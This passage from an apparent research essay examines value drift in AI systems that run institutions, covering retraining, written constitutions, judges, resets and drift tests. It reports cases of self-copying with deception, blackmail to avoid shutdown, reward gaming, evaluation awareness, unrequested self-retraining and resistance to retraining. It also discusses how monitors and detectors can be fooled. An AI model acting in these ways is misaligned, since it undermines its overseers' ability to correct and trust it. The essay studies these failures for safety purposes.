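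The model's values may not have changed. As the researcher notes, a model that starts to weigh AI interests like human ones may have a new value, or it may have believed all along that moral persons matter and now counts some AIs among them. The sympathetic answers fit the second explanation. The claim to be a moral person was a factual mistake, since the Consortium's finding was about eleven other systems. Both of these changes could come from beliefs alone. The secret copying looks more like a new aim, because having moral status does not entitle anyone to deceive the people in charge of them.

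This is a single invented fact, and it concerns AI itself, so it may affect a model more than most facts would. There were few conversations. The model's poor scores in the welfare interviews also had an artificial cause, because the auditor did not know about the experiment and accused the model of making up the Consortium. The researcher ran out of time and money before auditing the version that had only read about the finding.

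### Telling drift from learning

*AGI and Lock-in* asks what counts as drift and what as a proper reaction to new information. Finnveden and his co-authors say the answer depends on the goal, but they give three reasons to suspect that an AI has drifted.

One test is whether its wishes plainly contradict a clear statement of the original values. If the electoral commission's charter says that citizens must elect their government at least every five years, any sensible reader can see that a commission that replaces elections with predictions has broken it. If Qwen's developer had written down that Qwen must never deceive its operators, this test would also have flagged its plan to copy itself. But the test can't settle how many votes copied voters should get, because the charter's "one person, one vote" is consistent with giving each copy a vote or giving them one vote between them.

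Another reason for suspicion is that an earlier, less-informed version of the AI would object. Supervisors give the earlier version a short but faithful summary of what the newer one wants, and check whether it is confident that the newer one has broken a rule the earlier one never wanted broken. Bostrom and Shulman propose a similar safeguard, in which saved earlier states of a digital mind can veto later changes after seeing their effects. This test can catch betrayals that nobody thought to forbid in the charter, because the earlier version can still recognise them.

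However, the earlier version's verdict may depend heavily on who writes the summary. "One woman now casts 51 votes" would alarm almost any earlier version of the commission. "Fifty-one women with a shared past now cast one vote each" might not, though both summaries accurately describe the same rule. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest having limited AI systems search for accurate summaries that would make the earlier version object. This would make it hard to hide a betrayal behind pleasant wording, but it would also make legitimate learning hard to approve, since almost any major change has some true description that would shock someone who doesn't know the reasons for it. The earlier version could instead question the newer one at length. But the more of those reasons it hears, the less independent its judgment becomes, because it is taking in the same information that may have caused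 the drift.

The remaining reason for suspicion is that the AI's conclusion depends on something that should not matter by its own standards, such as the order in which it received the arguments. To test this, the commission could start 100 fresh copies of its original AI. It would first tell half of them about a billionaire who made a million copies of himself to win an election, and the other half about a copied nurse who has lived her own life for twenty years. It would then give all of them the rest of the evidence. If 30% of the first group and 80% of the second concluded that copies should have the vote, the original goal evidently did not settle the question, and the commission's answer would depend partly on which case its AI happened to receive first.

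If both groups gave the same answer, the commission could rule out that particular accident, but not a bias that all the copies share. The copies have identical weights, and they learned about voting from a world in which nobody had ever copied a voter. They might agree because of the charter's purpose or because of that gap in their experience.

Together, the tests are better at detecting obvious betrayals of a goal than at settling new questions about it. That may be nearly enough for a weapons ban, because the founders can state clearly what must never happen. The tests are much less useful for a goal such as democracy, where violations are harder to define.

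### Could the change be an improvement?

All three tests use the original AI or its charter as the standard, and the original may have been wrong. If British voters had set up an electoral commission in 1800 with values that could never change, it would have kept excluding women and most working men. Its supervisors would have classed every extension of the vote as drift. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that procedures against drift can also suppress changes that come from reflection and learning, and they hope many institutions would want such changes.

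They think it could be good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few sources of change that it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Bostrom and Shulman similarly advise against making too many permanent choices early, especially those that could remove the will to reverse them. This seems better than fixing every value, but it makes value drift harder to identify, because drift is defined as a change the institution would not endorse, and an institution that has already drifted may endorse the result. The commission that replaced elections with predictions would approve of its own reform. Judging the reform by what the commission would have endorsed beforehand avoids this problem, but by the same test the commission might also have refused to let women vote.

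Reflection would be less worrying if it tended to lead everyone to the same conclusions. Finnveden and his co-authors consider it possible that all institutions willing to pursue philosophy far enough would end up behaving in very similar ways, whatever values they started with. This could happen if moral realism is true and there are moral facts for them to discover. It could also happen through evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that an agent should give weight to the values of distant agents who reason as it does, because its own choices are evidence about theirs. If institutions would converge in this way, only those that refused to investigate certain questions could keep their different goals indefinitely.

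The paper claims only that such convergence does not seem impossible. Evidence for it would have to come from AI systems with different designs and training and opposed starting values. If those systems independently reached the same conclusions, that would be some reason to think they had discovered something. Agreement among models that learned from the same human writing would be much weaker evidence. Convergence would also not reassure every founder. A government that wants its weapons ban kept under all circumstances would not want a process of reflection that might lead to the ban being lifted.

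The founders of the electoral commission could avoid relying on convergence by allowing its values to change only by referendum. When copied minds appear, the commission would hold a referendum on whether they may vote. But it would first have to decide whether the copies may vote in that referendum.

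## Can an institution replace a frozen model with a retrained successor?

AI developers already combine fixed weights with new knowledge. They release a tested snapshot, leave its weights unchanged while people use it, and replace it some months later with a successor trained on newer material. The weapons agency could do the same, perhaps once a year. Its systems would learn only through notes and retrieved documents between replacements, and each new model would be trained on up-to-date chemistry. This looks like a sensible compromise, because HunterJay's case for frozen weights was strongest for a model that is regularly replaced.

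Replacing a frozen model with a retrained successor still puts the institution's values at risk, but the risk is concentrated at the hand-over. That helps because the institution knows exactly when to look for a change and can take its time checking. The benefit shrinks as hand-overs become more frequent.

### From yearly releases to a new model every five hours

*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, an undated blog post, considers a developer that collects successful records of its coding agent at work and trains a new model on them every month. The post calls this a stopgap because it improves the model's general understanding but not its grasp of its current situation, which it can learn about only from its context. An enforcement AI retrained every month would know more about how smugglers behave, but it would still need the case file to know what happened at a factory yesterday.

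The makers of the programming tool Cursor went much further with their coding model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a process that can release a new version every five hours. Software records users' responses to the current version, over billions of tokens, and turns them into rewards. The team uses the rewards to adjust all the weights, tests the new version, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. Speed matters because the method works best when the model in training is the same one that produced the answers. In a trial with users, the model's edits stayed in their code 2.28% more often, and they sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. For Tab, a model that suggests code, Cursor reports needing 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next training step.

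Each version of Composer has frozen weights while it is in use. But the process automatically turns experience into weight changes, so over a week it amounts to what Pacchiardi and colleagues call parameter-based continual learning. No sharp line separates this from yearly replacement. An agency that kept shortening the interval between replacements would end up with the kind of learning it froze the weights to avoid, yet it could still truthfully say that it never changed a model in use.

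Composer also learned things its developers did not want. The team at first discarded training examples with invalid requests to software tools, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, since these never counted against it. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it got no penalty for code it had not written. Its rate of editing fell steeply until the team noticed and changed the reward. An enforcement AI might likewise learn to ask a factory for more documents instead of ordering a seizure that could be wrong, and at any single hand-over this would look like slightly greater caution.

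Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because users want working code and complain when they don't get it. The agency could rely less on such complaints, because a government that wants fewer inspections has no reason to report an AI that has learned to postpone them.

### The odds over many hand-overs

Suppose each hand-over has a chance $p$ of changing the agency's values without anyone noticing, and that the hand-overs are independent. The chance of at least one such change in $n$ hand-overs is

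$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 0.1%, the chance is 63% over 1,000 hand-overs. At Composer's fastest pace, the agency would reach 1,000 hand-overs in about seven months. The table shows the chance over three centuries at the same risk per hand-over.

| Time between hand-overs | Hand-overs in 300 years | Chance of at least one unnoticed change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 30 | 3% |
| One year | 300 | 26% |
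| One month | 3,600 | 97% |
| Five hours | about 526,000 | almost 100% |

This probably overstates the risk of frequent updates, because five hours of training changes a model much less than ten years' worth. If the risk depended only on the total amount of training, splitting it into smaller updates would make no difference. But a short interval between updates leaves little time for testing, and a test is more likely to miss a small change than a large one.

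For a 90% chance of getting through a million hand-overs unchanged, $p$, the chance of a change at each hand-over, would have to be about one in ten million. An institution that replaced its model every year would need odds this low to last a million years, which is within the range that Finnveden and his co-authors discuss. Experience could not establish that the risk was so low, because 95% confidence would require about 28 million hand-overs without a failure, and unnoticed failures would not be counted.

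The calculation can also underestimate the chance of survival, because it treats $p$ as known. Suppose the founders think it equally likely that their method of replacement never fails and that it fails 1% of the time. Using the average risk of 0.5% would give the agency a 0.7% chance of surviving 1,000 hand-overs. Its actual chance is about 50%, because the agency will survive them all if the method never fails and almost certainly won't if it fails 1% of the time. Survival therefore depends much more on whether the method is sound than on luck at any one hand-over.

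### Training from the last model or from the original

How long an error lasts depends on which weights each successor starts from. In chained training, this year's model starts from last year's weights, so it inherits earlier errors and may add new ones. Random errors largely cancel, as they do between the steps of a single training run, but errors in the same direction add up. If each of 300 replacements lowered the share of cases in which the model requires surprise inspections by 0.1 percentage points, the total drop would be 30 percentage points.

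The agency could instead keep the original weights and train every successor from them. The model of year 300 would then be one round of training away from the original rather than 300. A mistake from year 40 would be gone in year 41, unless it had also entered the training material.

Earlier models wrote most of the agency's files, so a successor trained on those files could pick up the earlier models' leniency even if it started from the original weights. Training on three centuries of new knowledge could also move a model much further from the original than training on one year's worth, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that models forget more the further they move.

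Small errors from any source build up when each successor is trained from the one before it, but only errors passed on through the records build up when each is trained from the original model. The agency has some control over the records. It could train each successor on a current chemistry textbook instead of everything recorded since the agency's founding, and leave out earlier models' judgements.

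*LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to make chained training safer. Models learn six sets of preferences one after another, with replay to limit forgetting, and training concentrates on examples the model has not yet mastered. The method multiplies the usual loss by $(1-\sigma)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the model's confidence that the better of two answers is better. This factor is 0.25 at 50% confidence but only 0.01 at 90%, so examples the model has already learned well have little further effect on it. Li and colleagues report better retention than with existing methods.

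The store of old examples has a fixed size, and once it is full, new examples replace the oldest ones. This would be dangerous for a long-lived institution. At the weapons agency, the oldest examples would be the founders' own, so the agency would have to reserve permanent space for them.

No published experiment seems to compare chained training with training from the original over many generations, although researchers could run one cheaply on small models. Training from the original is also inherently limited, because the original network can learn only as much as its size and design allow. The agency may eventually need to train an entirely new network, as developers often do for a new generation of models, and that successor would inherit no weights.

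### Do values carry over between generations?

Commercial models offer some evidence, although their developers are trying to improve the models' values rather than keep them constant. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, never misbehaved in these tests. This reflects well on Anthropic's training, but it also shows how much a disposition can change within a generation or so, which matters to an institution that wants its successors to resemble their predecessors.

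Test scores could mislead an institution that is replacing its model. An institution that compared only scores would have approved Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an improvement. Anthropic had trained it on scenarios like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become much better at recognising them. When researchers partly suppressed its internal signal that it was being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

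Newer models may be even harder to compare with older ones. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If the old model explained its decisions and the new one doesn't, supervisors lose one of the easiest ways to tell whether both decide for the same reasons.

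*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made a much broader comparison. It put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and placed their answers on the same ten scales as those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. The leading models clustered at the edge of the human range and varied much less than people do. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and its successor GPT-4.1 were closest to the same type of person, out of five types. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, which belong to the same generation, were closest to different types, although they shared the same top three values in a different order.

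The tight cluster suggests that similar training methods lead to similar general attitudes even when no weights carry over, which is mildly encouraging for replacement. But the study compares models at one point in time and does not follow a line of successors. Its scales also measure broad values, such as a taste for novelty or power, so two models could match on all ten scales and still differ on a specific decision, such as whether to warn a government before an inspection.

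### Can selection outpace drift?

Developers reject models that behave badly, and this selection might keep values in place even if each round of training disturbs them a little. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, however, examines the "Alignment Drift Hypothesis" that an AI which starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers select for alignment, if their measures are fixed and unreliable.

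They compare an aligned model to a warm pot in a cold room. Few of the possible arrangements of molecules leave the pot warm, so random motion tends to cool it. A test can keep models aligned until they drift into forms of misalignment that it misses, just as a burner can keep the pot warm until the gas runs out.

Clymer and colleagues then point out a weakness in their own analogy. A misaligned model that passes every test is also an unusual arrangement, so it isn't obvious why random changes would produce one. The hypothesis requires that there be far more ways for a model to be secretly misaligned than aligned. It also requires a path between the two along which performance never drops noticeably, and that long training favour whichever group is larger. They know of no tests of these claims.

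Their first simulation follows 10,000 agents, each with its own rate of drift. Some are detectable if they become misaligned and others are not. At every step the developers remove the misaligned agents they can detect and replace them with aligned ones, whose traits they copy from the current population. The fast drifters get caught early, so slow drifters come to dominate, and the aligned share falls only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If it fell 2 percentage points each time the number of steps doubled, it would fall about 20 points over 1,000 steps and about 40 over a million. With a constant 0.1% risk at every step, practically no line of models would last a million steps. But the result depends heavily on how many slow drifters there are at the start. If there are few, undetectable misalignment has time to build up before they dominate.

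The weapons agency could not count on this effect. The simulated developers choose among thousands of agents and have an endless supply of aligned replacements, but an agency with a single line of successors has no alternatives to choose from. To create some, the agency could train many candidates at each hand-over and keep its original model as a source of replacements.

Another simulation covers training against a misalignment detector. Whenever the detector reports a problem, training makes the model a little more aligned but also the detector a little easier to fool. Over time the detector overstates the model's alignment, and small harmful changes go uncorrected. This stops if fooling the detector also makes the model worse at its job. Clymer and colleagues do not know how much worse it makes real models, and the example of Sonnet 4.5 suggests the effect may sometimes be small.

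The experimental evidence is mixed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no training in harmlessness or honesty, yet its reasoning seems mostly benign. Clymer and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on ordinary instructions and found little change in how often it chose illegal ways to gain power. In GPT-4o mini, misalignment rose and then fell, and they could not explain why. They guess that the hypothesis is wrong or that the effect it predicts is too slow to matter, partly because developers can keep improving their tests.

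That guess seems reasonable for a developer over the next decade, but it is less reassuring for an institution that wants to keep everything fixed for centuries. If the agency's founders freeze its tests along with its goals, they create the conditions that the hypothesis describes. Selection might even work against them. *Returning to ARC* argues that if a smart enough system drifted into ambitious long-term goals, training could reinforce the shift and make the system more capable without correcting its goals. A model attached to its values may also resist retraining, and *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* mentions a case of this in Claude 3 Opus.

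Drift may also not be entirely random. Kutasov and colleagues think the Claude 4 models blackmailed people because their safety training had not covered such situations, so they fell back on how AIs behave in the text they first learned from, including science fiction. If they are right, each new network's default character depends on what people and machines have written about AI by the time someone trains it, which the institution's founders can't control.

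### Keeping the values in a document

An institution can pass on a written statement of values even when no weights carry over. Anthropic has one for Claude, which it calls a constitution. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss in *Scaling Laws* how the company uses this 20,000-word document in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Error correction could preserve such a text perfectly for a million years, so an institution could keep it unchanged and train every successor to follow it.

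Kutasov and colleagues tested how much a constitution can shape a model's conduct. They trained a model on generated texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, before its ordinary chat training. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although they had not designed the material to prevent blackmail. In another experiment, the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

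Training a model on the reasons for good behaviour reduced misconduct more than training it on examples of the behaviour alone. The team trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations like those in the tests, and misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, misconduct fell to about 3%. A small set of conversations in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as 28 times as much test-like material, and did better on a broader audit. A weapons agency should therefore train its successor models on why surprise inspections matter, as well as on thousands of past inspections.

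But a successor learns the document largely through an earlier model's interpretation of it. For the advice conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 drafted the answers, reread the relevant part of the constitution and revised the answers to fit it. Without the revision, the trained model's misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%. If the earlier model misinterprets a clause, its successor learns the error, so the agency again has a chain of models even though the document never changes. The agency could have its original model write the examples every time, but that model's training would not cover new weapons.

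A model can also know the document without fully adopting it. After this training, models gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap persisted in Opus 4.5. In December 2026, seven months after these results, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training carried over and some did not. But their best results come from tests using fictional scenarios on older models, while Lindsey was assessing the company's wider experience, so a founder should give Lindsey's later judgement more weight.

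Even a successor that adopts the charter's whole text learns what the words mean from the language of its own time. If chemists in 2300 use "weapon" only for devices that explode, a model trained on their writing could read a ban on chemical weapons much more narrowly than the founders did. Courts have the same difficulty with old constitutions. The agency could keep a large collection of decided cases with the charter to show what the words covered.

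OpenAI's experience suggests that good examples are hard to write. On 29 October 2026 the company revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the Spec requires in difficult cases. Two readers of the same text are most likely to disagree about those cases.

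The revision also shows that the document can change. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI added guidance on how memories and past conversations should inform a model's view of what people want, and dropped much of its detailed advice on style. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that the Spec now calls the model GPT instead of "the assistant". Even the new name may affect behavior, since Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better in one test when the AI was named Claude than when it had another name.

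Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that Claude's earlier constitution relied more on explicit principles and less on judging each situation. Both companies made these changes deliberately, so they are policy rather than drift. But a document that relies on broad values and judgement contains less of the institution's values than one with detailed rules, so more depends on the weights of whichever model reads it.

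Models also lag behind changes to the text that governs them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing Reuters, reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) that OpenAI's current models did not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that the company was exploring new training methods. If the weapons treaty's members amended the agency's charter, its AI might keep following the old version until the next hand-over, and perhaps after it.

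OpenAI's choice to make faithfulness to human intent a model's first value would not suit every institution, because such a model will change its aims when the people it answers to change theirs. This is desirable in a commercial assistant, and probably safer for everyone while alignment remains unreliable. But an enforcement AI built on the same principle would uphold the ban only as long as the officials directing it wanted it to.

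## Can an institution stay on course when its individual AI systems drift?

The weapons agency may have to accept that some of its AI systems will drift, through their notes, through training or at a hand-over. That need not cause institutional drift, a change in the goals that the whole institution pursues. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and his co-authors, describes procedures that could keep an institution on course even if some of its systems drift. Most of these shift power from systems that have worked and learned for a long time to systems that have hardly changed.

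Suppose that in the agency's 120th year a member state builds a device whose magnetic pulses make people's nerves release too much of a chemical the body makes, paralysing them for an hour. The state calls it a humane tool for its police. A neighbouring state calls it a nerve weapon and asks the agency to seize it. The charter bans weapons that harm people "through chemical action", but its founders never considered a weapon that contains no chemicals and acts through the victim's own. The enforcement AI for this region has dealt with both governments for six years, and it recommends leaving the device alone. It may be right, or it may have come to care more about good relations with the state that built the device than about the ban.

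### Asking the original AI

The agency can start a fresh copy of its original AI from a file that error correction has kept intact, and ask it to judge the dispute. This copy has never dealt with either government, so the events of those six years cannot have changed its values.

Finnveden and his co-authors would start such judges only for unfamiliar or high-stakes decisions. Workers would handle everything else, trying to do what the judges would recommend. This makes the workers easier to check, because supervisors don't have to compare two complicated sets of values. They can ask a worker to predict a ruling before the judges give it, then see whether the worker carries out the ruling. Such a worker also has a reason to ask when a case is unclear, whereas one relying on its own version of the agency's values might act without asking. The regional offices are also less likely to develop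 conflicting readings of the charter and clash over them.

Under central judging, a mistake by the judges spreads to every office. The proposed remedy is to keep several interpreters and have them settle their disagreements before anyone acts on a ruling.

The original AI is the least likely of the agency's systems to have drifted, but it also has no information about events after its training and less information about the device than the other systems.

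### The briefing problem

Before it can judge the dispute, the original AI has to learn what magnetic pulses do to nerves and how police forces and armies operate in year 120. Finnveden and his co-authors concede that using a fresh judge protects it only from information it doesn't need. What it has to learn for the case may still shift its values or leave the right answer unclear.

Experiments have had mixed results on how easily a briefing can sway a model. Qwen3-32B became more willing to side with an AI against its user after reading about one invented scientific finding. In Kaplan's test, a smaller Qwen model gave no harmful answers to new medical questions after 100 harmful medical exchanges, but it left 46 of the 240 questions unanswered. A judge could likewise resist a corrupt briefing and still fail to reach a verdict. But the exchanges in Kaplan's test were only examples of bad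 advice, while a briefing on the device would contain arguments about what the ban means.

As with the copied voters, the verdict may also depend on who writes the summary. The enforcement AI knows most about the device, but it is the system under suspicion. A writer less familiar with the case would be easier to trust but more likely to leave out something important. A judge that reads only one page may misunderstand the dispute, but a judge that reads all six years of files will have seen everything that might have corrupted the enforcement AI.

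To depend less on any one author, the agency can brief many copies of the original differently, as in the test for order effects. The copies can then compare their conclusions and advise on what to tell the next group. For example, neither government had supplied the medical records of people on whom the police have used the device, and the early copies might ask for them. The paper predicts that this will remove much of the arbitrariness, but not all of it.

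If the copies still disagree, a cautious agency can choose an option that is clearly not catastrophic, even if it is not the best. It might order the state to keep the devices under seal until the treaty's members vote. If one argument keeps dividing the judges, the agency could even build a weak AI to recognise that argument and keep it away from the other systems. This would stop the argument from doing damage, but it would also stop the agency from learning from an argument that may be correct.

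### When a majority vote helps

With many judges available, the agency can also take a vote. Suppose that each of five judges has a 10% chance of having drifted and that these chances are independent. A drifted majority needs at least three of them, which has a probability of

$$10 \times 0.1^3 \times 0.9^2 + 5 \times 0.1^4 \times 0.9 + 0.1^5 \approx 0.9\%.$$

The vote cuts the risk by more than 90%. But if all five judges read the same briefing and it sways either all of them or none, the risk stays at 10%.

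In practice, the judges would probably share part of the risk. Suppose the briefing sways all the judges together 5% of the time, and independent drift raises each judge's total risk to the same 10% as before.

| Number of judges | Drifted majority, all risk independent | Half the risk shared | All risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% | 10% |
| 25 | less than 0.001% | 5.0% | 10% |

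Going from five judges to 25 barely reduces the risk in the middle case, because the judges share a 5% risk that adding more of them cannot reduce. The agency would gain much more from a second, independently written briefing.

Voting can make a wrong verdict more likely. If a misleading briefing gives each judge a 60% chance of being wrong, a majority of five judges will be wrong 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 judges about 98% of the time. Finnveden and his co-authors recommend using votes only to counter drift that is effectively random, and they would use judges with slightly different backgrounds.

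More variety among the judges would make their votes more independent. Copies of one model share every flaw in its weights, so the agency might want judges trained by different teams on different data. But the agency trusts the original AI because its founders tested it thoroughly, and those tests don't cover a judge with different training. The more the judges differ from the original, the more the agency has to rely on its ability to check each new one.

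### Resetting the workers

Most of the agency's work can't wait for a panel of judges, so its ordinary workers also have to stay close to the original. The agency can often reset each worker to a tested snapshot, which clears what it has learned since. Resets limit how long a drifted worker stays in its job, though they don't prevent drift. They also make testing easier, because a worker that is reset every ten days never has more than ten days of new experience.

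The drawback is that every fresh worker has to learn the job by reading. Suppose this takes five days, a worker drifts once in 1,000 days on average, and nobody notices the drift until the next reset.

| Days between resets | Share of time spent reading in | Share of time spent drifted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.5% |
| 30 | 17% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 5% | 5% |
| 300 | 2% | 14% |

If a day of drifted work is as bad for the agency as a day of lost work, it should reset its workers about every 100 days. If a drifted day is 100 times as bad, it should reset them about every ten days, and they will spend half their time reading. These figures are invented, but an agency that considers drift much worse than delay will end up with workers who have little experience of their cases.

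A fresh worker also has to read about the work it is taking over. If it reads its predecessor's notes, it may pick up the predecessor's leniency, as some models did when they took over from GPT-4o mini in the investment experiments. The original letters and inspection reports are safer, but reading them makes each reset slower.

Resets also depend on the weights staying as the agency left them. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) reports that agents with access to training tools have retrained and replaced their own models without being asked, so an institution has to enforce a freeze.

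### Supervision by systems that know less

Some work takes too long for frequent resets. To inspect the new device, the agency needs a detector for magnetic pulses, and an AI engineer might have to study the subject for months. For such research, Finnveden and his co-authors suggest finding the smallest change to a trusted AI that gives it the necessary skill, and testing the changed system thoroughly. Copies that have spent much less time on the subject would then have to approve every insight or design the changed system produces.

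Such a supervisor can prevent a disaster without understanding every detail. It would probably notice if the engineer proposed to publish plans for the device, but it would have more trouble noticing that the engineer had set the detector's threshold just high enough to miss one state's model. It may also reject good designs because it can't follow the reasoning behind them, which limits the agency to new engineering that its less experienced systems can understand.

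Explaining the reasoning to the supervisor would help with this, but might expose the supervisor to the argument that changed the engineer's goals. One proposed solution is to let the supervisor monitor a few of the engineer's internal signals, chosen to show whether the engineer's goals have changed but not why.

Current measurements are not precise enough to detect drift reliably. Kaplan measured power-seeking from a Qwen model's activations. Fine-tuning on correct medical advice shifted the reading, and the harmful content in other training sets added a further shift about half as large. The correct advice did not make the model act in a more self-interested way, so an alarm based on this reading would have gone off falsely.

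### Measuring drift

Even good supervisors see only the situations that come up at work, so the agency also has to test its systems as they learn. When many workers need to know about the device, the agency can teach a few copies first and test whether their goals have changed before teaching the rest.

Any such test needs known error rates, and Kaplan's instrument from October 2026 is designed to provide them. It measures self-interest, for example, with 30 questions, each worded six ways. To find out how much the results vary when nothing has changed, Kaplan put all the questions to each model twice and compared the answers. Across 40 combinations of model and settings, the comparison showed a false difference twice for self-interest, once for willingness to accept being stopped or modified, and never for refusing harmful requests. The first two rates are close to or below the 5% expected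 by chance. At a 5% rate, an agency that tested one disposition every year for 300 years would get about 15 false alarms.

Kaplan also calculated the smallest drift that the instrument would detect four times out of five. For self-interest, this was about 3 percentage points when Qwen reasoned before answering, and between 6.5 and 11 points when it did not or when the model was Llama. For refusals, with only 35 questions, it was between 11 and 23 points. Adding questions would help more than improving the judge of the answers, because most of the noise comes from the tested model's randomness. But halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions. To detect a change of 1 point instead of 3, the agency would need about 270 questions instead of 30.

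Which earlier version the agency compares against matters as much as the number of questions. If a worker drifts by 1 point a year, a test that can detect a 3-point change will rarely find a difference between this year's version and last year's, but a comparison with the original should reveal the drift within a few years. The agency should run both versions on the same machine, because readings of one unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers.

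Kaplan argues that the AI marking the answers can be less capable than the model it tests. If it makes the same mistakes on the old version and the new one, they cancel out in the comparison. The agency could therefore use its original AI as the marker for a very long time. But if the marker doesn't understand magnetic weapons, it will miss growing leniency about them in every version, and the comparison won't show the change.

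The instrument also can't rule out deliberate concealment. AI judges rated its questions 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test, and a model that recognises a test can behave better than usual. In Kaplan's data, answers to the questions that looked most like tests drifted no less than answers to the others. This suggests that the models weren't hiding drift, but Kaplan did not study models that try to hide it.

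Finnveden and his co-authors think testers can deal with this if they are at least as capable as the system they test, because they will notice any clue that could reveal the test. An institution that never improves its AI can always meet this condition. An institution that does improve its AI could make each new system only slightly more capable than its testers and have several testers check it.

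### Testing where a system is heading

A test result describes a system as it was on the day of the test, and a system that keeps learning will change afterward. Chan notes in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single unchanging model. Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a system may move from the version that passed its tests, and retesting it automatically when it exceeds that limit. He also warns that a system that learns from everything may learn from its tests how to pass them. To avoid this, the agency can test a copy of the system and then delete the copy.

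Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study the whole path a learning system may take. Evaluators would run copies of the system through long simulated deployments, pausing the learning at intervals to test each copy's abilities and tendencies. They could script some events, let simulated people react to the system, and let the system choose some of its next steps. At the weapons agency, a hundred copies might each spend ten simulated years dealing with a government that rewards advance notice of inspections. If thirty of them started giving advance notice, the agency would know that its AI workers were at risk of the same drift before it happened in any real office.

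The simulated careers would also provide training data for a predictive monitor, a separate program that forecasts a system's behaviour from its present state and upcoming experiences. The monitor might warn the agency that the office handling the magnetic device was likely to become lenient within a year.

These forecasts may fail for the same reason as long-range weather forecasts. In a chaotic system, a small difference $\delta_0$ between two starting states grows roughly as

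$$\delta(t) \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t},$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive growth rate. If the difference doubles every month, an error of one part in a million becomes as large as the thing being measured after about 20 months. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only ten months.

A system may also have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour that it settles into and tends to keep. The office that announces more of its visits because announced visits turn up few violations has settled into one. An office that starts with surprise visits might find many violations and settle into the opposite habit. If every simulated office started with surprise visits, the evaluators would never see the other pattern. They therefore can't rule out a dangerous pattern by collecting good runs, although a single bad run would prove that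 one exists.

Pacchiardi and colleagues don't know how serious these problems are in real AI systems, and they recommend testing existing systems to find out. They also suggest designing systems that are easier to predict. In one design, each update brings systems with different histories closer together. This should make forecasts more reliable, but it would presumably also make old lessons fade, including the useful ones. Another design uses a circuit breaker that stops or reverses learning when the monitor can no longer predict where it will lead. In the device dispute, this would stop learning just when the agency met something new.

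### Recreating months of memory

A simulated career also has to resemble a real one. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* warns that an AI that is aligned when deployed may become a consistent schemer through updates to its long-term memory. Testers would therefore want to see how the AI behaves with a realistic memory before releasing it.

Evaluators can produce a memory of any size, but according to *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real work are much harder to imitate. The enforcement AI's advice on the device might stem from a threat that a minister made four years earlier, which led to a concession, then to two years of good cooperation, and finally to a note that this government responds best to patience. A random collection of a million plausible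 notes would be unlikely to contain such a chain.

Every few months, the agency could instead copy a real worker, including its memory, and test the copy. The testers would not have to invent a past for it, but this method is expensive and can reveal drift only after it has happened. They would also have to make the simulated situation consistent with what the worker remembers. A worker that remembers yesterday's talks with the minister may well notice if today's simulated minister has forgotten them.

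### Retraining before redeployment

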